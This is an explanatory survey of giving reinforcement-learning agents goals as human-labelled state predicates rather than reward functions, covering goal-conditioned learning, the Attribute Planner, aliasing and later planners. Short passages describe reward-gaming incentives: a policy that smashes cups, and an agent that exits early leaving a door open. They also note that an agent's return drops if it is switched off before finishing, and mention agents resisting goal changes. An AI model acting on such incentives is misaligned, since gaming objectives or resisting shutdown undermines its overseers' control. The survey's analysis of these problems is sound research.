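# Specifying an Agent's Goals with Human-Defined State Predicates Instead of Rewards

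## Rewards, goals and what it means to control an agent's objective

An artificial agent that acts over many steps, such as a household robot or a game-playing program, needs some statement of what it should achieve. In reinforcement learning, where agents learn by trial and error, this is usually a reward function, which gives a number for each step. The agent learns to maximize the total. An alternative is to use predicates over states, which are conditions that are either true or false of the world at a given moment, such as "the cup is on the shelf". People choose and name the conditions, label example states to show when each one holds, and train a detector on the labels. The agent then works toward the combination of conditions someone sets as its goal.

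State predicates are attractive because they make an agent's objective easier to control. Anyone can read "the cup is on the shelf" and change it to "the cup is in the sink", but it is much less obvious how to read or change a reward formula full of weights. How far this advantage holds depends on how predicates and rewards differ as ways of setting an objective, and mathematically they differ less than one might expect.

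### States, actions and rewards

Suppose a robot arm in a kitchen has to put a cup on a shelf. A state is a complete description of the robot's environment at one moment, including the angle and speed of every joint, the position of the cup, and whether the cupboard door is open. An action is something the robot can do next, such as moving the gripper two centimetres to the left or closing its fingers. Each action leads to a new state, which is partly random because the cup may slip. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that the robot uses to pick its next action.

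*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), an OpenAI paper on training robot arms, gives the standard formal version, called a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a distribution of starting states, the probabilities p(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward function r(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state and action.

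If the robot collects rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, its return is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

and training looks for the policy with the highest expected return. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of the same reward now. Discounting therefore favours getting things done quickly, whether or not anyone thought about speed when writing the reward.

A real robot seldom has direct access to the state. It has camera images and joint readings, which Murphy (2024) calls observations in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length survey of the field. Murphy treats the case where observations reveal the full state as a simplifying assumption. This assumption matters for predicates because "the cup is on the shelf" is a condition on the state, and the robot has only observations to judge whether it is true.

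Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximizing the expected sum of a single number received at each step. In their *Reinforcement Learning* lecture slides, Sutton and Barto ask whether such a signal is an adequate notion of a goal and answer "maybe not, but it is surprisingly flexible".

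Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when the hypothesis holds. They treat a goal as a preference between histories, or between gambles over histories, where a history is a full record of what the agent observed and did. They then prove that a reward function depending only on the latest step can capture the preference if and only if the preference meets five conditions. Four are the classic axioms of expected utility theory:

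- Any two gambles are comparable, even if the verdict is indifference.
- Preferences do not run in circles.
- Mixing the same third outcome into both sides of a comparison never reverses it.
- For any outcome ranked between two others, some gamble on those two is exactly as good.

The remaining condition, which concerns time, is that adding the same step to the start of two histories must either leave the difference in value between them unchanged or shrink it by a factor fixed for that step. This factor is the discount.

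A suitable reward function exists for a large class of goals, but it can be hard to write. A designer who wants the cup on the shelf might reward the robot for bringing its gripper near the cup, give a larger reward for a firm grasp, add another for reducing the distance between cup and shelf, and subtract something for jerky movement. Each term needs a weight, and bad weights can produce a robot that hovers over the cup or grips it forever. Andrychowicz and colleagues cite a project whose objective for stacking one brick on another had five relatively complicated terms that all needed careful weighting.

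### Goals as conditions on states

A goal predicate is a function g from states to {0, 1}. For the kitchen robot, g(s) = 1 if the cup is on the shelf in state s, and 0 otherwise. The goal set is the set of all states where the predicate is true, G = {s : g(s) = 1}. This set is very large. It includes states with the cup at either end of the shelf, upright or upside down, with the cupboard door open, and with a broken plate on the floor. Because the predicate depends only on whether the cup is on the shelf, the designer does not have to consider these other details, but also does not rule any of them out.

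The idea predates modern reinforcement learning and comes from classical planning, the branch of artificial intelligence that searches for sequences of actions. In *STRIPS*, Fikes and Nilsson (1971) described a problem solver for robots at the Stanford Research Institute. It represents the world as a collection of logical statements and searches for a sequence of operations that leads to a world in which a given goal formula can be proved. In a technical note from the year before (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970), the goal of pushing a box to place b becomes the formula "there is some u such that u is a box and u is at b", which any box can satisfy.

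Each operation in STRIPS has preconditions, a list of statements to add and a list of statements to delete. In the kitchen, an operation "place the cup on the shelf" would require the robot to be holding the cup and standing at the shelf. It would add "the cup is on the shelf" and delete "the robot is holding the cup". All other statements stay unchanged. The planner chains such operations together until the goal formula follows from the statements, without using numbers to score behaviour. However, somebody has to supply correct statements about the world and correct descriptions of every operation, which is difficult in a kitchen.

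Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning still specifies a goal but does not need hand-written operations. The policy receives the goal as an input alongside the state, so one network can learn to put the cup on the shelf, in the sink or on the table. Andrychowicz and colleagues define goals as predicates. Each goal g has a function f_g from states to {0, 1}, and the agent succeeds by reaching any state where f_g is 1. In their robot-arm tasks, the predicate was true when an object was within a fixed distance of a target position. The simulator provided the object's position, so they did not need to detect it.

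An attribute is a predicate that people have chosen and named for describing states and setting goals. The attributes available to an agent make up its vocabulary. In *Composable Planning with Attributes*, Zhang, Lerer and colleagues (2018) built a planner with such a vocabulary, in which the attributes people define determine which goals anyone can later set.

### Turning a predicate into a reward

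Any goal predicate can be converted into a reward function. The robot starts outside the goal set and receives a reward of 1 on the step that first brings the state into the goal set, and 0 on every other step. The episode ends on arrival. If the robot arrives on step T, its return is γ^(T−1). If it never arrives, its return is 0. When γ < 1, maximizing expected return means arriving with high probability and soon. When γ = 1, it means maximizing only the probability of arriving.

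The episode must end when the robot reaches the goal, or the robot must at least receive the reward only once. Otherwise, the robot could repeatedly take the cup down and put it back, collecting a reward of 1 each time.

Andrychowicz and colleagues instead give a reward of −1 on every step until the goal holds. If the episode again ends on arrival and has no time limit, the return is (γ^(T−1) − 1)/(1 − γ) for any γ below 1. This is the previous return shifted and rescaled, so both rewards rank all policies in the same order.

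Converting the predicate into a reward adds a discount factor, γ, which can change which policy training favours. Suppose one policy always gets the cup onto the shelf on step 10, while a faster one gets it there on step 5 half the time and otherwise smashes it. With γ = 0.9, the careful policy has an expected return of 0.39 and the fast one 0.33. With γ = 0.8, the figures are 0.13 and 0.20, so training would favour the policy that smashes half the cups. The predicate "the cup is on the shelf" is the same in both cases, so whoever set the discount factor chose between these policies, rather than the person who wrote the predicate.

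How the reward is assigned also matters. *Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) converts planning goals into rewards by having the agent end the episode with an exit action and earn a positive reward for each goal fact that holds when it exits. This works as intended for a goal with a single fact, but with several facts the rewards add up, so the agent can do better by exiting before all of them are true. Suppose the goal is "the cup is on the shelf and the cupboard door is closed", each fact earns a reward of 1, γ = 0.9, and closing the door takes seven more steps once the cup is in place. Exiting at once is then worth 1, while closing the door first is worth 2 × 0.9⁷, or about 0.96, so the optimal robot leaves the door open. Giving the reward only when the whole predicate is true removes the problem.

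An agent can fail to learn from a reward even when that reward correctly specifies the goal. A robot that moves at random almost never puts a cup on a shelf, so its reward almost never changes. Andrychowicz and colleagues show this difficulty with a toy problem in which an agent must match a target pattern of n bits by flipping one bit at a time. A standard learning algorithm solved it only up to n = 13. They then replayed each failed attempt as if its outcome had been the goal. For example, an attempt that leaves the cup on the counter fails at "on the shelf" but is a good example of how to achieve "on the counter". With this change, the same algorithm solved the problem for up to 50 bits. In the robot-arm tasks, a reward that indicated only success or failure, combined with this kind of replay, worked better than rewards shaped to guide the arm.

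Zhang and colleagues also convert goals into rewards. Their agent receives no reward for the final tasks people care about, but in the general version of the method, its low-level policy trains on a reward of 1 for reaching a nearby set of attributes and 0 for missing it. The phrase "predicates instead of rewards" therefore accurately describes what people supply but is somewhat misleading about how the agent is trained.

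*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) separates the form of a goal from its meaning, as linguists separate the grammar of a sentence from what it describes. A reward of 7 means nothing on its own, since different sets of numbers can express the same preference between policies. Two goals with the same meaning can still differ in how convenient they are to use. Reward functions suit the standard algorithms for computing the value of a policy. The case for predicates has to be that they suit people, who can write, inspect and edit a named condition whatever numbers the software derives from it.

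A fair comparison of predicates and rewards gives people the same named facts and has them express an objective either as a condition on those facts or as numbers attached to them. Rani and colleagues compare the two this way. Comparing "the cup is on the shelf" with a five-term formula with tuned weights would mostly compare a simple objective with a complicated one, since a designer could also write the cup objective as a reward function, "1 if the cup is on the shelf, otherwise 0". Some reward functions can't be converted into predicates, because they express things that no predicate over states can.

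### Four parts of controllability

"Control" can mean several things, and a system can allow one kind without another. ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), an international technical specification, defines controllability as the property that allows a controller, human or otherwise, to intervene in a system's functioning. The system must be able to represent its own state to the controller, and to accept and execute the controller's instructions. A kitchen robot with a status screen and a working stop button could meet both conditions without anyone in the house knowing what it was trained to pursue. The EU's AI Act is slightly broader. The European Commission's *Article 14* text on high-risk systems lists correctly interpreting a system's output, overriding or reversing it, and halting the system in a safe state.

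For an agent's objective, four abilities matter: reading the objective, predicting what follows from it, changing it, and stopping or correcting the agent. Rani and colleagues give exact versions of two of them. Their prediction problem is to decide whether a given course of behaviour is optimal under a given objective. Their specification problem runs the other way, from a desired course of behaviour to an objective that makes it optimal, and anyone who changes a robot's goal has to solve it. The case for human-defined predicates then comes to one claim per ability:

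1. Reading: a person who knows the vocabulary can look at the goal and say which states count as success, without working through weights, sums and discounts.
2. Predicting: a person can tell from the goal where the agent will end up, and do so more reliably than from a reward function.
3. Changing: a person can give the agent a new objective by editing a condition, and a goal-conditioned policy can pursue it without new training.
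4. Stopping and correcting: a goal that is either met or unmet gives the task an end point, so people get a natural moment to check the result, and an agent that has finished has nothing left to gain by carrying on.

Some of these claims can be true while others are false. A goal can be readable even if its detector misclassifies a cup in front of the shelf as a cup on it. From the goal "the cup is on the shelf", a person can predict where the cup will end up, but not what will happen to the glasses on the way. Changing the goal to "the cup is in the sink" is quick, but it has no useful effect if the policy never learned to reach the sink.

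The claim about stopping has the least support from the definitions alone. Under the conversion above, the robot's expected return falls to zero if someone permanently switches it off before the cup is on the shelf, whether the reward was derived from a predicate or written by hand.

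## How an agent plans with human-labelled attributes

Some goals require a sequence of movements that the agent has never practised as a whole. A kitchen robot might know how to move a cup from the sink to the table and from the table to the shelf, and then receive the goal "the cup is on the shelf" while the cup is in the sink. It needs a way to find intermediate conditions that it can reach one after another. The Attribute Planner, which Zhang and colleagues built at Facebook AI Research and New York University, was an early system that combined human-defined attributes, a detector trained on labelled examples, a goal-conditioned policy for short movements, and a planner that sequences those movements.

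### What the agent learns

The attribute detector is a neural network that takes an observation, such as a camera image, and outputs the attribute set. The policy takes the observation and a target attribute set and outputs a probability for each possible action. The transition table records how often the policy gets from one attribute set to another within a few steps. The table can be pictured as a graph with a node for every attribute set and an arrow, or edge, for every transition, labelled with its success rate.

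Training runs in this order:

1. Fit the detector. People supply observations paired with the correct attribute sets, and ordinary supervised learning fits the network to them. If a program can compute the attributes directly, for example from a simulator's internal data, the designers can skip this step.
2. Explore. The agent acts, and the detector reads the attribute set after each action. Every time the attribute set changes, the agent adds one to its count for that transition.
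3. Train the policy and fill the table. The agent picks a neighbour of its current attribute set, meaning one that it reached directly from there during exploration, and tries to get to it. It favours neighbours that it saw often. After each attempt it updates the policy and records whether the attempt succeeded. The entry in the table is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts.

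Random actions would work for the second step in principle, but they mostly repeat the same easy transitions. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a separate exploration policy with a bonus for rare transitions, inversely proportional to the square root of the number of times the transition has occurred. The bonus for the fourth occurrence is half the bonus for the first, and the bonus for the hundredth is a tenth of it.

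This bonus did worse than random actions in their small grid worlds. As the counts grow, the bonus shrinks toward zero for every transition, so the agent has little reason to prefer one over another. They replaced it with a bonus based on how rare a transition is relative to all the others. With the new bonus, the agent found all 25 edges of the graph in one game, while random actions found 18.6 on average.

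Besides the exploration bonus, training uses a reward of 1 if the policy reaches a neighbouring attribute set, according to the detector, and 0 otherwise. In the grid worlds, Zhang and colleagues also subtracted 0.1 for every step, a hand-chosen number like those in ordinary reward functions. The block-stacking policy was trained without rewards, because every transition in that task takes a single action. The agent took random actions, observed the resulting attribute set, and learned to predict which action had produced it.

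### Planning the safest route

At test time, someone supplies a target attribute set. The planner looks for the path through the graph whose steps are most likely to all succeed. It estimates this probability by multiplying the steps' success rates.

Suppose the kitchen robot has three attributes: "the cup is in the sink", "the cup is on the table" and "the cup is on the shelf". Moving the cup straight from the sink to the shelf is a long reach that succeeds 50% of the time. Moving it from the sink to the table succeeds 90% of the time, and from the table to the shelf 80%. Going via the table therefore succeeds 72% of the time (0.9 × 0.8), which is better than the direct route.

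Standard route-finding methods add up distances instead of multiplying probabilities. Logarithms turn one into the other, so the planner gives each edge a cost of minus the logarithm of its success rate. With natural logarithms, the two routes cost:

- direct: −ln 0.5 = 0.69
- by way of the table: −ln 0.9 − ln 0.8 = 0.11 + 0.22 = 0.33

Of two routes, the one with the lower total weight always has the higher chance of success. An edge that never fails has a weight of zero, and the weight grows without limit as the success rate approaches zero.

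The planner finds the route with the lowest total weight using Dijkstra's algorithm, which repeatedly extends the lowest-weight partial route found so far. Starting from the sink, it records a weight of 0.11 for the table and 0.69 for the shelf. The table has the lower weight, so the planner extends that route first and reaches the shelf with a total weight of only 0.33. It replaces the 0.69 with 0.33 and stops because no partial route with a lower weight remains.

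The robot then aims for the table. After each action, the detector reads the attributes again and the planner computes a new route from the current attribute set. If the cup falls on the floor, all three attributes become false, and the planner treats this like any other attribute set. If the robot learned during training how to get from there to the table, it picks up the cup and continues. Otherwise, the graph contains no route for it to follow.

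Multiplying the success rates assumes that the steps are independent and ignores second attempts. Both simplifications affect which route the robot takes. If a failed attempt leaves the cup where it was, the direct route needs 1/0.5 = 2 attempts on average, and the detour needs 1/0.9 + 1/0.8, or about 2.4. A robot that loses only time by retrying would therefore do better to reach straight for the shelf, but this planner would still go by way of the table. Multiplying the success rates suits a cup that smashes when it falls. The predicate "the cup is on the shelf" does not specify how cautious the robot should be. That depends on the cost function the designer gives the planner, much as it depended on the discount factor when the predicate became a reward.

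### Which attributes to choose

Zhang and colleagues advise that the attributes in a vocabulary must be able to express the goals people will want to set, and that there should be few of them. Each additional attribute can multiply the number of attribute sets, which spreads the same amount of practice over more edges and makes every success rate less reliable.

Their remaining requirement is called ignorability. The chance of getting from one attribute set to another should depend only on the attribute set the agent starts from, and the other details of the state should make no difference. In symbols, let f(s) be the attribute set of state s. For a given policy, ignorability requires that

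P(reach ρ′ | f(s)) = P(reach ρ′ | s)

for every state s and every target attribute set ρ′. The actions that the policy takes may still depend on the details. A robot can reach left for one cup and right for another, as long as it succeeds equally often.

When ignorability fails, states can share an attribute set but differ in what the agent can do from them, which is called aliasing. Aliasing is common in the block-stacking experiment, where coloured blocks stand on a three-by-three grid and the attributes describe only their positions relative to one another. Suppose the red block is to the left of the blue and yellow blocks, and the plan is to move it to their right. The attribute set is the same whether blue and yellow stand in the middle column or the right-hand column, but one move is enough in the first case, while in the second there is no position further right.

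The transition table averages over these cases. If the move always works from the first arrangement and never from the second, and the agent started from the first in four out of five attempts, the table shows a success rate of 0.8, although the true chance is 1 or 0 in each arrangement. Retrying does not help, because the failed move leaves the attribute set unchanged, so the planner computes the same route and the agent attempts the same impossible move. Zhang and colleagues show an example in which the agent gets stuck this way while trying to put a green block in front of two blocks that are already in the front row.

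People can remove this case of aliasing by adding attributes such as "the blue block is in the right-hand column", but this enlarges the graph, which the advice to keep attributes few was meant to prevent. Attributes that specify the exact position of every block leave no aliasing on this grid, but they lose most of the simplification that attributes were supposed to provide. Zhang and colleagues suggest starting with the few attributes needed to state the goals and refining some of them when aliasing appears.

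Researchers in classical planning knew of a similar problem decades earlier. When a planner uses a simplified description of the world, ideally every plan that succeeds in the simplified world has a working counterpart in the real one. This is called the downward refinement property. According to *The Fast Downward Planning System* (2011), actual planning domains can rarely guarantee it, so Bacchus and Yang, who introduced the property in 1994, also analysed planning when a simplified plan has a working counterpart only with some probability below 1. The Attribute Planner takes a similar approach, but its table holds a separate probability for each transition, estimated from experience.

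Another response is to check a plan before relying on it. The planner in *Predicate Invention for Bilevel Planning* (2022) searches on two levels. An outer search proposes a plan in terms of predicates, and an inner search tries to turn it into concrete movements. If the inner search fails, the outer search proposes a different plan. Such a planner could discard the move to the right of blue and yellow before the robot attempted it. But it needs a model of what each movement will do in the exact current state, and the Attribute Planner has no such model. The two-level planner can also miss solutions, because it never returns to a plan it has abandoned.

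### Results on stacking blocks

Zhang and colleagues tested the planner in three kinds of simulated environment. The block-stacking environment is the most informative because it is the only one where the agent worked out the attributes from images.

Each action drops one of four differently coloured blocks at one of the nine positions on the grid, which gives 36 actions. A block with another on top of it cannot move. According to the main text, the vocabulary has 36 attributes, such as "blue is on top of yellow", but the appendix describes the goal as a list of 48 values. The agent trained only on single moves from random arrangements. Its tests included reaching a new random arrangement, which typically takes three to eight moves, and stacking all four blocks in a fixed order.

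The planner reached the new arrangement in 66.7% of trials. The best policy trained by reinforcement learning reached it in 17.0%, even though its training tasks grew gradually from single moves to the full test. On the tower, the planner succeeded in 98.5% of trials, and no reinforcement-learning policy succeeded in more than 2.9%.

The most useful comparison is with a policy that, like the planner's own, learned to predict actions from single moves, but had no planner on top. It solved all the one-move tasks but only 9.1% of the multi-step tasks, compared with 66.7% for the planner. Since both systems could make individual moves, most of this difference comes from having a graph to plan with. The comparison with reinforcement learning is harder to interpret because Zhang and colleagues did not test hindsight replay, the method that made success-or-failure rewards workable for Andrychowicz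 and colleagues. A stronger baseline that used it might have narrowed the gap.

Aliasing explains most of the planner's failures. It succeeded on 98.9% of single-move tasks, and if a plan's moves failed independently at that rate, even eight in a row would succeed about 91% of the time. The actual figure was 66.7%. Single-move tasks never expose aliasing because their goals are always one move away from the exact starting arrangement. A plan is built from attribute sets, so it can include a move that the blocks do not allow. Zhang and colleagues also attribute the failures to aliasing, and they found that training a weaker detector made little difference. The planner probably does so much better on the tower because the tower can stand at any of the nine positions, so blocks at the edge of the grid seldom get in the way.

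They also tested how much the table of success rates contributes by replacing each transition's success rate with the share of exploratory moves out of the first attribute set that had ended in the second. Performance on multi-step tasks fell from 66.7% to 29.7%, and on the tower from 98.5% to 62.2%. The replacement measures how common a transition is when the agent acts at random, but planning depends on how reliable the transition is when the agent attempts it. With 36 possible actions, a move that always works may still make up only a few percent of random moves. Real success rates let the planner avoid transitions that aliasing often blocks.

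The planner did far worse when the agent could drop a block anywhere on the surface instead of at one of nine positions. Its success rate fell to 17% on multi-step tasks, still higher than any other method's, and to 0.4% on the tower, below the 4.4% of one reinforcement-learning policy. The agent now completed only 64.1% of single-move tasks. At that rate, three independent moves would all succeed 26% of the time and eight would all succeed 3% of the time, so the weaker policy could explain the 17% without any additional aliasing.

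### Grid worlds and StarCraft

The other environments test planning when each transition takes many actions. In the switches game, an agent walks around a small grid and must set four switches to given colours. Each switch has four possible colours, and pressing it changes it to the next one, so a task can take up to twelve transitions. In the crafting game, the agent collects materials and combines them at special squares to make a requested item. The attributes are the items the agent carries.

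StarCraft is a strategy game in which players gather resources to build a base and an army. The agent had 500 steps to meet goals such as having one barracks and two marines. To do this, it had to mine ore, build the barracks and train the marines in a workable order. The attributes were counts of ore and of each type of unit. Each count is equivalent to a group of true-or-false predicates, such as "there are exactly two marines". The larger version of the task added two more types of building.

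| Task | Attribute Planner | Best reinforcement-learning policy | Source of the attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks, new arrangement | 66.7% | 17.0% | Detected from images |
| Blocks, tower of four | 98.5% | 2.9% | Detected from images |
| Switches | 83.1% | 33.3% | Part of the observation |
| Crafting | 99.8% | 51.5% | Part of the observation |
| StarCraft, small version | 31.7% | 18.9% | Part of the observation |
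| StarCraft, large version | 35.2% | 2.3% | Part of the observation |

In StarCraft, Zhang and colleagues supplied the attributes because no single unit can see the whole map. In the grid worlds, the observation already had entries for the current attributes, and Zhang and colleagues report no detector accuracy for those games. The high scores on switches and crafting are therefore evidence about planning, but provide little evidence about whether an agent can recognise attributes for itself.

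Reinforcement learning did especially badly when it trained directly on the final tasks. It solved none of the switches tasks, presumably because random actions almost never earned the reward. The planner avoids this problem because its policy is trained only to reach neighbouring attribute sets. A harder task has more neighbouring sets, but each takes about as few steps to reach as before. This fits the StarCraft results, where reinforcement learning's success rate dropped from 18.9% to 2.3% in the larger version and the planner's did not fall. Even so, the planner failed at about two thirds of the StarCraft tasks.

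Exploration made a large difference in StarCraft because a plan can only include transitions that the agent encountered during training. In the small version, random actions found only 2,047 edges, and a planner built on them succeeded 6.4% of the time. With the bonus for rare transitions, the agent found 120,000 edges, and the success rate rose to 31.7%.

### How the graph grows

A vocabulary of n true-or-false attributes allows up to 2ⁿ attribute sets, or about 69 billion for the 36 block attributes. Nearly all of these are physically impossible, since four blocks can stand on nine positions in only 9 × 10 × 11 × 12 = 11,880 ways, counting every order of stacking. Even so, after ten million practice moves the agent had found 238,969 edges in the graph and was still finding more.

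A large graph needs a lot of practice before it becomes useful. With 10,000 practice moves, the agent could do half of the single-move tasks but only 3% of the multi-step ones, because most of the graph was missing. Its success rate on multi-step tasks rose to 47% with 100,000 moves and 66.7% with a million, but only to 70.7% with ten million. By then there were usually several paths to any goal, so more edges helped little, and more practice does not fix aliasing.

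In the larger StarCraft task, the graph had 420,000 edges. The agent had 14 million steps to train its policy and measure success rates, or about 33 steps per edge if spread evenly. A single attempt could last up to 50 steps, so many of the success rates must have been based on very few attempts or none. Zhang and colleagues had already reduced the graph by counting ore in units of 25, to avoid needing separate edges for every possible amount.

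Later the same year, some of the same researchers addressed the problem of graph size in *Planning with Arithmetic and Geometric Attributes* (Folqué, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2018). They replaced the table with a neural network that predicts whether a transition is possible, given the current attribute values and the proposed change to them. If the agent has learned that it can pick up an object when three are left on the map, the network can predict that it can probably do so when seven are left. With the original table, the agent would have to learn that separately. The rest of the method stays the same, including Dijkstra's algorithm and the logarithmic costs.

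In a maze where a switch determines which kind of object the agent can collect, the new version succeeded on 89.3% of tasks and the original planner on 9.6%. In a trading game, the rates were 93% and 88%. Folqué and colleagues explain this smaller gap by how easily an exploring agent moves around that game's graph. The new version needs more human input, because someone has to specify an attribute's structure, such as whether it is a count or a setting that cycles back to its start. Folqué and colleagues gave each environment the correct structure and call this unrealistic for many real situations. They also assumed the agent knew the attribute values, so these experiments had no detector either.

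Later work with simulated robot arms shows how fast the problem grows with the number of objects. In *Grounding Language to Autonomously-Acquired Skills via Goal Generation*, Akakzia, Colas and colleagues (2020) described three blocks with nine predicates about which blocks are close together and which is above which. Only 35 combinations of these predicates were physically possible. They point out that a designer who lists predicates need not know in advance which combinations the robot can reach, or write a reward function for each. The agent rewards itself when the current combination matches its goal.

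With five blocks, the same kinds of predicate give 30 true-or-false values and about 70,000 reachable combinations. Akakzia, Serris and colleagues (2022), in *Help Me Explore*, built a planner called GANGSTR for this setting. Like the Attribute Planner, it estimates a success rate for each edge, multiplies the rates along a path and uses Dijkstra's algorithm to find the safest route. Its graph could grow to more than 500,000 edges, too many to measure one at a time. The designers made two changes to cope:

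- The agent adds an edge only if the change comes from moving a single block.
- Edges that differ only in which block plays which role share their results. Putting red on blue is about as hard as putting green on yellow. Five blocks can swap roles in 120 ways, so each estimate draws on 120 times as much experience, and its margin of error shrinks by a factor of about eleven.

GANGSTR controls its gripper with continuous movements and still learned to build stacks of five blocks. Planning over attributes can therefore work with continuous actions, even though the Attribute Planner did poorly with them. GANGSTR had easier inputs, though, because it received exact block positions and correct predicate values instead of images. Without the graph, its success rate fell by more than 45 percentage points.

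The agent also needed help exploring. On its own, it never discovered stacks of four or five blocks. It did so when a simulated teacher with a complete map of the possible combinations proposed goals just beyond what the agent had already found. The teacher did this in only 0.2% of training episodes and never demonstrated how to stack anything. An agent given the right predicates may therefore still fail to discover what it can do with them, but a few well-chosen goals that use the same predicates can be enough to help it.

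### Rules and invented predicates

Recent systems avoid storing an entry for every transition by learning general rules. *Learning Bilevel Policies over Symbolic World Models for Long-Horizon Planning* (Chen, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) presents BISON, a system that learns these rules from demonstrations. BISON is given a set of predicates, a function that reads their values from observations, and a description of what each high-level action requires and changes. These descriptions resemble the hand-written operations of STRIPS, so people must again specify some of what the Attribute Planner learned by exploring.

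BISON works backward through each demonstration to find what must have been true before each action for the rest to reach the goal. Suppose a demonstration ends with the robot placing a cup on the shelf. Before that action, the robot had to be holding the cup and standing at the shelf. Before the preceding action, a move from the sink to the shelf, it had to be holding the cup and standing at the sink. The system then replaces the particular objects with variables. The last step becomes a rule that if the goal is for x to be at place y, and the robot is holding x and standing at y, then it should put x down at y.

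A rule like this covers any number of objects. Chen and colleagues trained BISON on demonstrations with three objects and tested it with up to ten. It succeeded in an average of 79% of trials across eight simulated environments, and in 99% on the basic block task. When they tested only the high-level decisions, without the physical movements, the rules solved problems with 10,000 blocks in a few seconds, while a standard planner struggled with a few hundred.

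They prove that the rules can handle arbitrarily many objects if, among other conditions, the parts of the goal can be achieved independently and in any order. The guarantee does not cover a goal such as "the cup is on the shelf and the cupboard door is closed" if the shelf is inside the cupboard, because a robot that closes the door first has to open it again. It also applies only to high-level decisions. BISON's failures often came from the neural network that carries out the movements, as the Attribute Planner's did when blocks could go anywhere. Aliasing also remains a problem. Chen and colleagues extend the downward refinement property to actions with uncertain outcomes, but they rely on predicates that satisfy it well enough to guide the robot.

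People may not have to choose all of those predicates. In *Unifying Deep Predicate Invention with Pre-trained Foundation Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), people supply the predicates for goals and for fixed properties such as colour, and the UniPred system invents the others it needs for planning. One task is to put toys in a box and then wipe the table. Planning this requires a way to tell when the table is clear enough to wipe, even if nobody supplied a predicate for that.

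In UniPred, a language model proposes new predicates and predicts which of the robot's actions make each one true or false. UniPred trains a classifier for each proposal on demonstrations. If the classifier cannot fit the prediction, the language model receives this result and revises its proposal. Finally, UniPred keeps the predicates that help a planner reproduce the demonstrated plans with little search. During execution, the robot checks the predicates after every action and replans if an action fails, much as the Attribute Planner does.

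People still choose the predicates that state the goal, but the predicates that determine the route come from a search for whatever makes planning work. Wang and colleagues give the example of an invented predicate named "toy_table_0". A person would have to work out its meaning from the states in which its classifier outputs true.

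## Changing and combining goals without retraining

Suppose a robot has learned to put a cup on the shelf, and its owner now wants the cup in the sink. The owner can edit a reward function as quickly as a predicate, replacing "1 if the cup is on the shelf" with "1 if the cup is in the sink". But the robot will behave the same way until someone retrains its policy, because an ordinary policy takes only the state as input and the reward affects it only during training.

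With a goal-conditioned policy, the owner can switch the goal from shelf to sink without retraining anything, provided that training covered both. The goal "the cup is in the dishwasher" would achieve nothing if the robot never practised with the dishwasher. The Attribute Planner needs less coverage, because it can chain short transitions into routes to new goals. (Whether an agent has reasons to resist a change of goal is a separate problem.)

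### Goals that leave some conditions open

People often care about only some of the attributes. The owner may want the cup on the shelf and not mind whether the cupboard door ends up open or closed. The Attribute Planner handles such a goal by looking for the route most likely to reach any attribute set that matches the stated conditions. If routes that leave the door open are more likely to succeed, the robot leaves it open.

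Zhang and colleagues tested partial goals on block stacking by giving the planner a random 70% of the attributes in each multi-step goal. With 36 attributes, this leaves about 11 unspecified, so up to 2¹¹ = 2,048 attribute sets could match each goal, although most are physically impossible. The planner had never seen a partial goal in training, but it succeeded on 63.5% of these tasks, compared with 66.7% with complete goals. The reinforcement-learning policy that did best on complete goals fell from 17.0% to 0.2%, perhaps because goals with missing entries were unlike any it had trained on.

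It is slightly surprising that the planner did worse at all with the partial goal, since any arrangement that meets the complete goal also meets the partial one. This is possibly because a partial goal gives the planner more routes to compare, so the route with the highest estimated chance of success is more likely to be one that the transition table overestimates.

### Choosing which variables count

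The Attribute Planner needs a graph to handle partial goals. *Goal Sets, Not Goal States* (Vélez García, Cazorla and Pomares, 2026) introduced Goal-Set Hindsight Relabeling, which trains the policy itself to accept partial goals. The method extends hindsight replay, which treats a failed attempt as a successful attempt at whatever it achieved.

The method learns from recordings of a robot's movements that contain no rewards. A common way to use such recordings is to pick a later state as the goal and count an attempt as successful only if it reproduces that state in full. In one of the simulated tasks, where a robot arm moves a cube, the state has 28 numbers, including the arm's joint angles and speeds. The task depends only on the three that give the cube's position, but the policy must also learn to match the other 25. Designers can avoid this by choosing the relevant variables before training,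 but then the policy accepts only goals defined by those variables. Changing the variables requires retraining, which took about an hour and a half per run on one graphics card in these experiments.

Goal-Set Hindsight Relabeling makes the choice of variables an input. A goal consists of a reference state g, which gives the desired values, and a binary query q, which has a 1 for each variable that counts and a 0 for each variable that does not. Together they define a goal set:

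G(g, q) = {s : sᵢ = gᵢ for every i where qᵢ = 1}

Exact equality is too strict for continuous quantities, so the success test allows a tolerance ε. If the query marks k variables, a state s passes when

(1/k) Σ qᵢ(sᵢ − gᵢ)² ≤ ε

If the query marks only the cube's position, the cube must end up near its target and the arm can be anywhere. If it marks every variable, the goal is again the full reference state.

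A state that the robot reached belongs to many goal sets at once. With 28 variables there are 2²⁸ − 1, or about 268 million, possible queries, and the state is an example of success for all of them. Training uses this as follows:

1. Take a step from the recordings, consisting of a state, an action and the next state.
2. Choose a reference state from the recordings, often one that came later in the same recording.
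3. Choose a random query.
4. Build the goal input from the query, the current state and the reference state, with placeholders for the unmarked variables. The policy also receives the complete current state, since it needs to know where the arm is.
5. Use the success test to relabel the step as a success or failure for this goal, and update the policy with the learning algorithm's usual method.

To use the trained policy, a person supplies a reference state and a query.

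Vélez García and colleagues tested the method with five learning algorithms on five manipulation tasks. Average success rose from 24.5% with full-state goals to 55.0% with the method, close to the 60.6% achieved by policies trained on a fixed, hand-chosen set of variables. Averaged over the algorithms, success rose from 45% to 89% on tasks with one cube, but only from 6% to 31% on tasks with two. In simple mazes, where the state contains little besides the agent's position, all three approaches scored about 47%. One would expect this if the improvement comes from ignoring irrelevant variables.

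A single trained model was also tested on seven kinds of goal for the one-cube task, with only the query and the reference state changed. An attempt counted as successful if it met the goal at any moment, even if the cube or arm then moved away.

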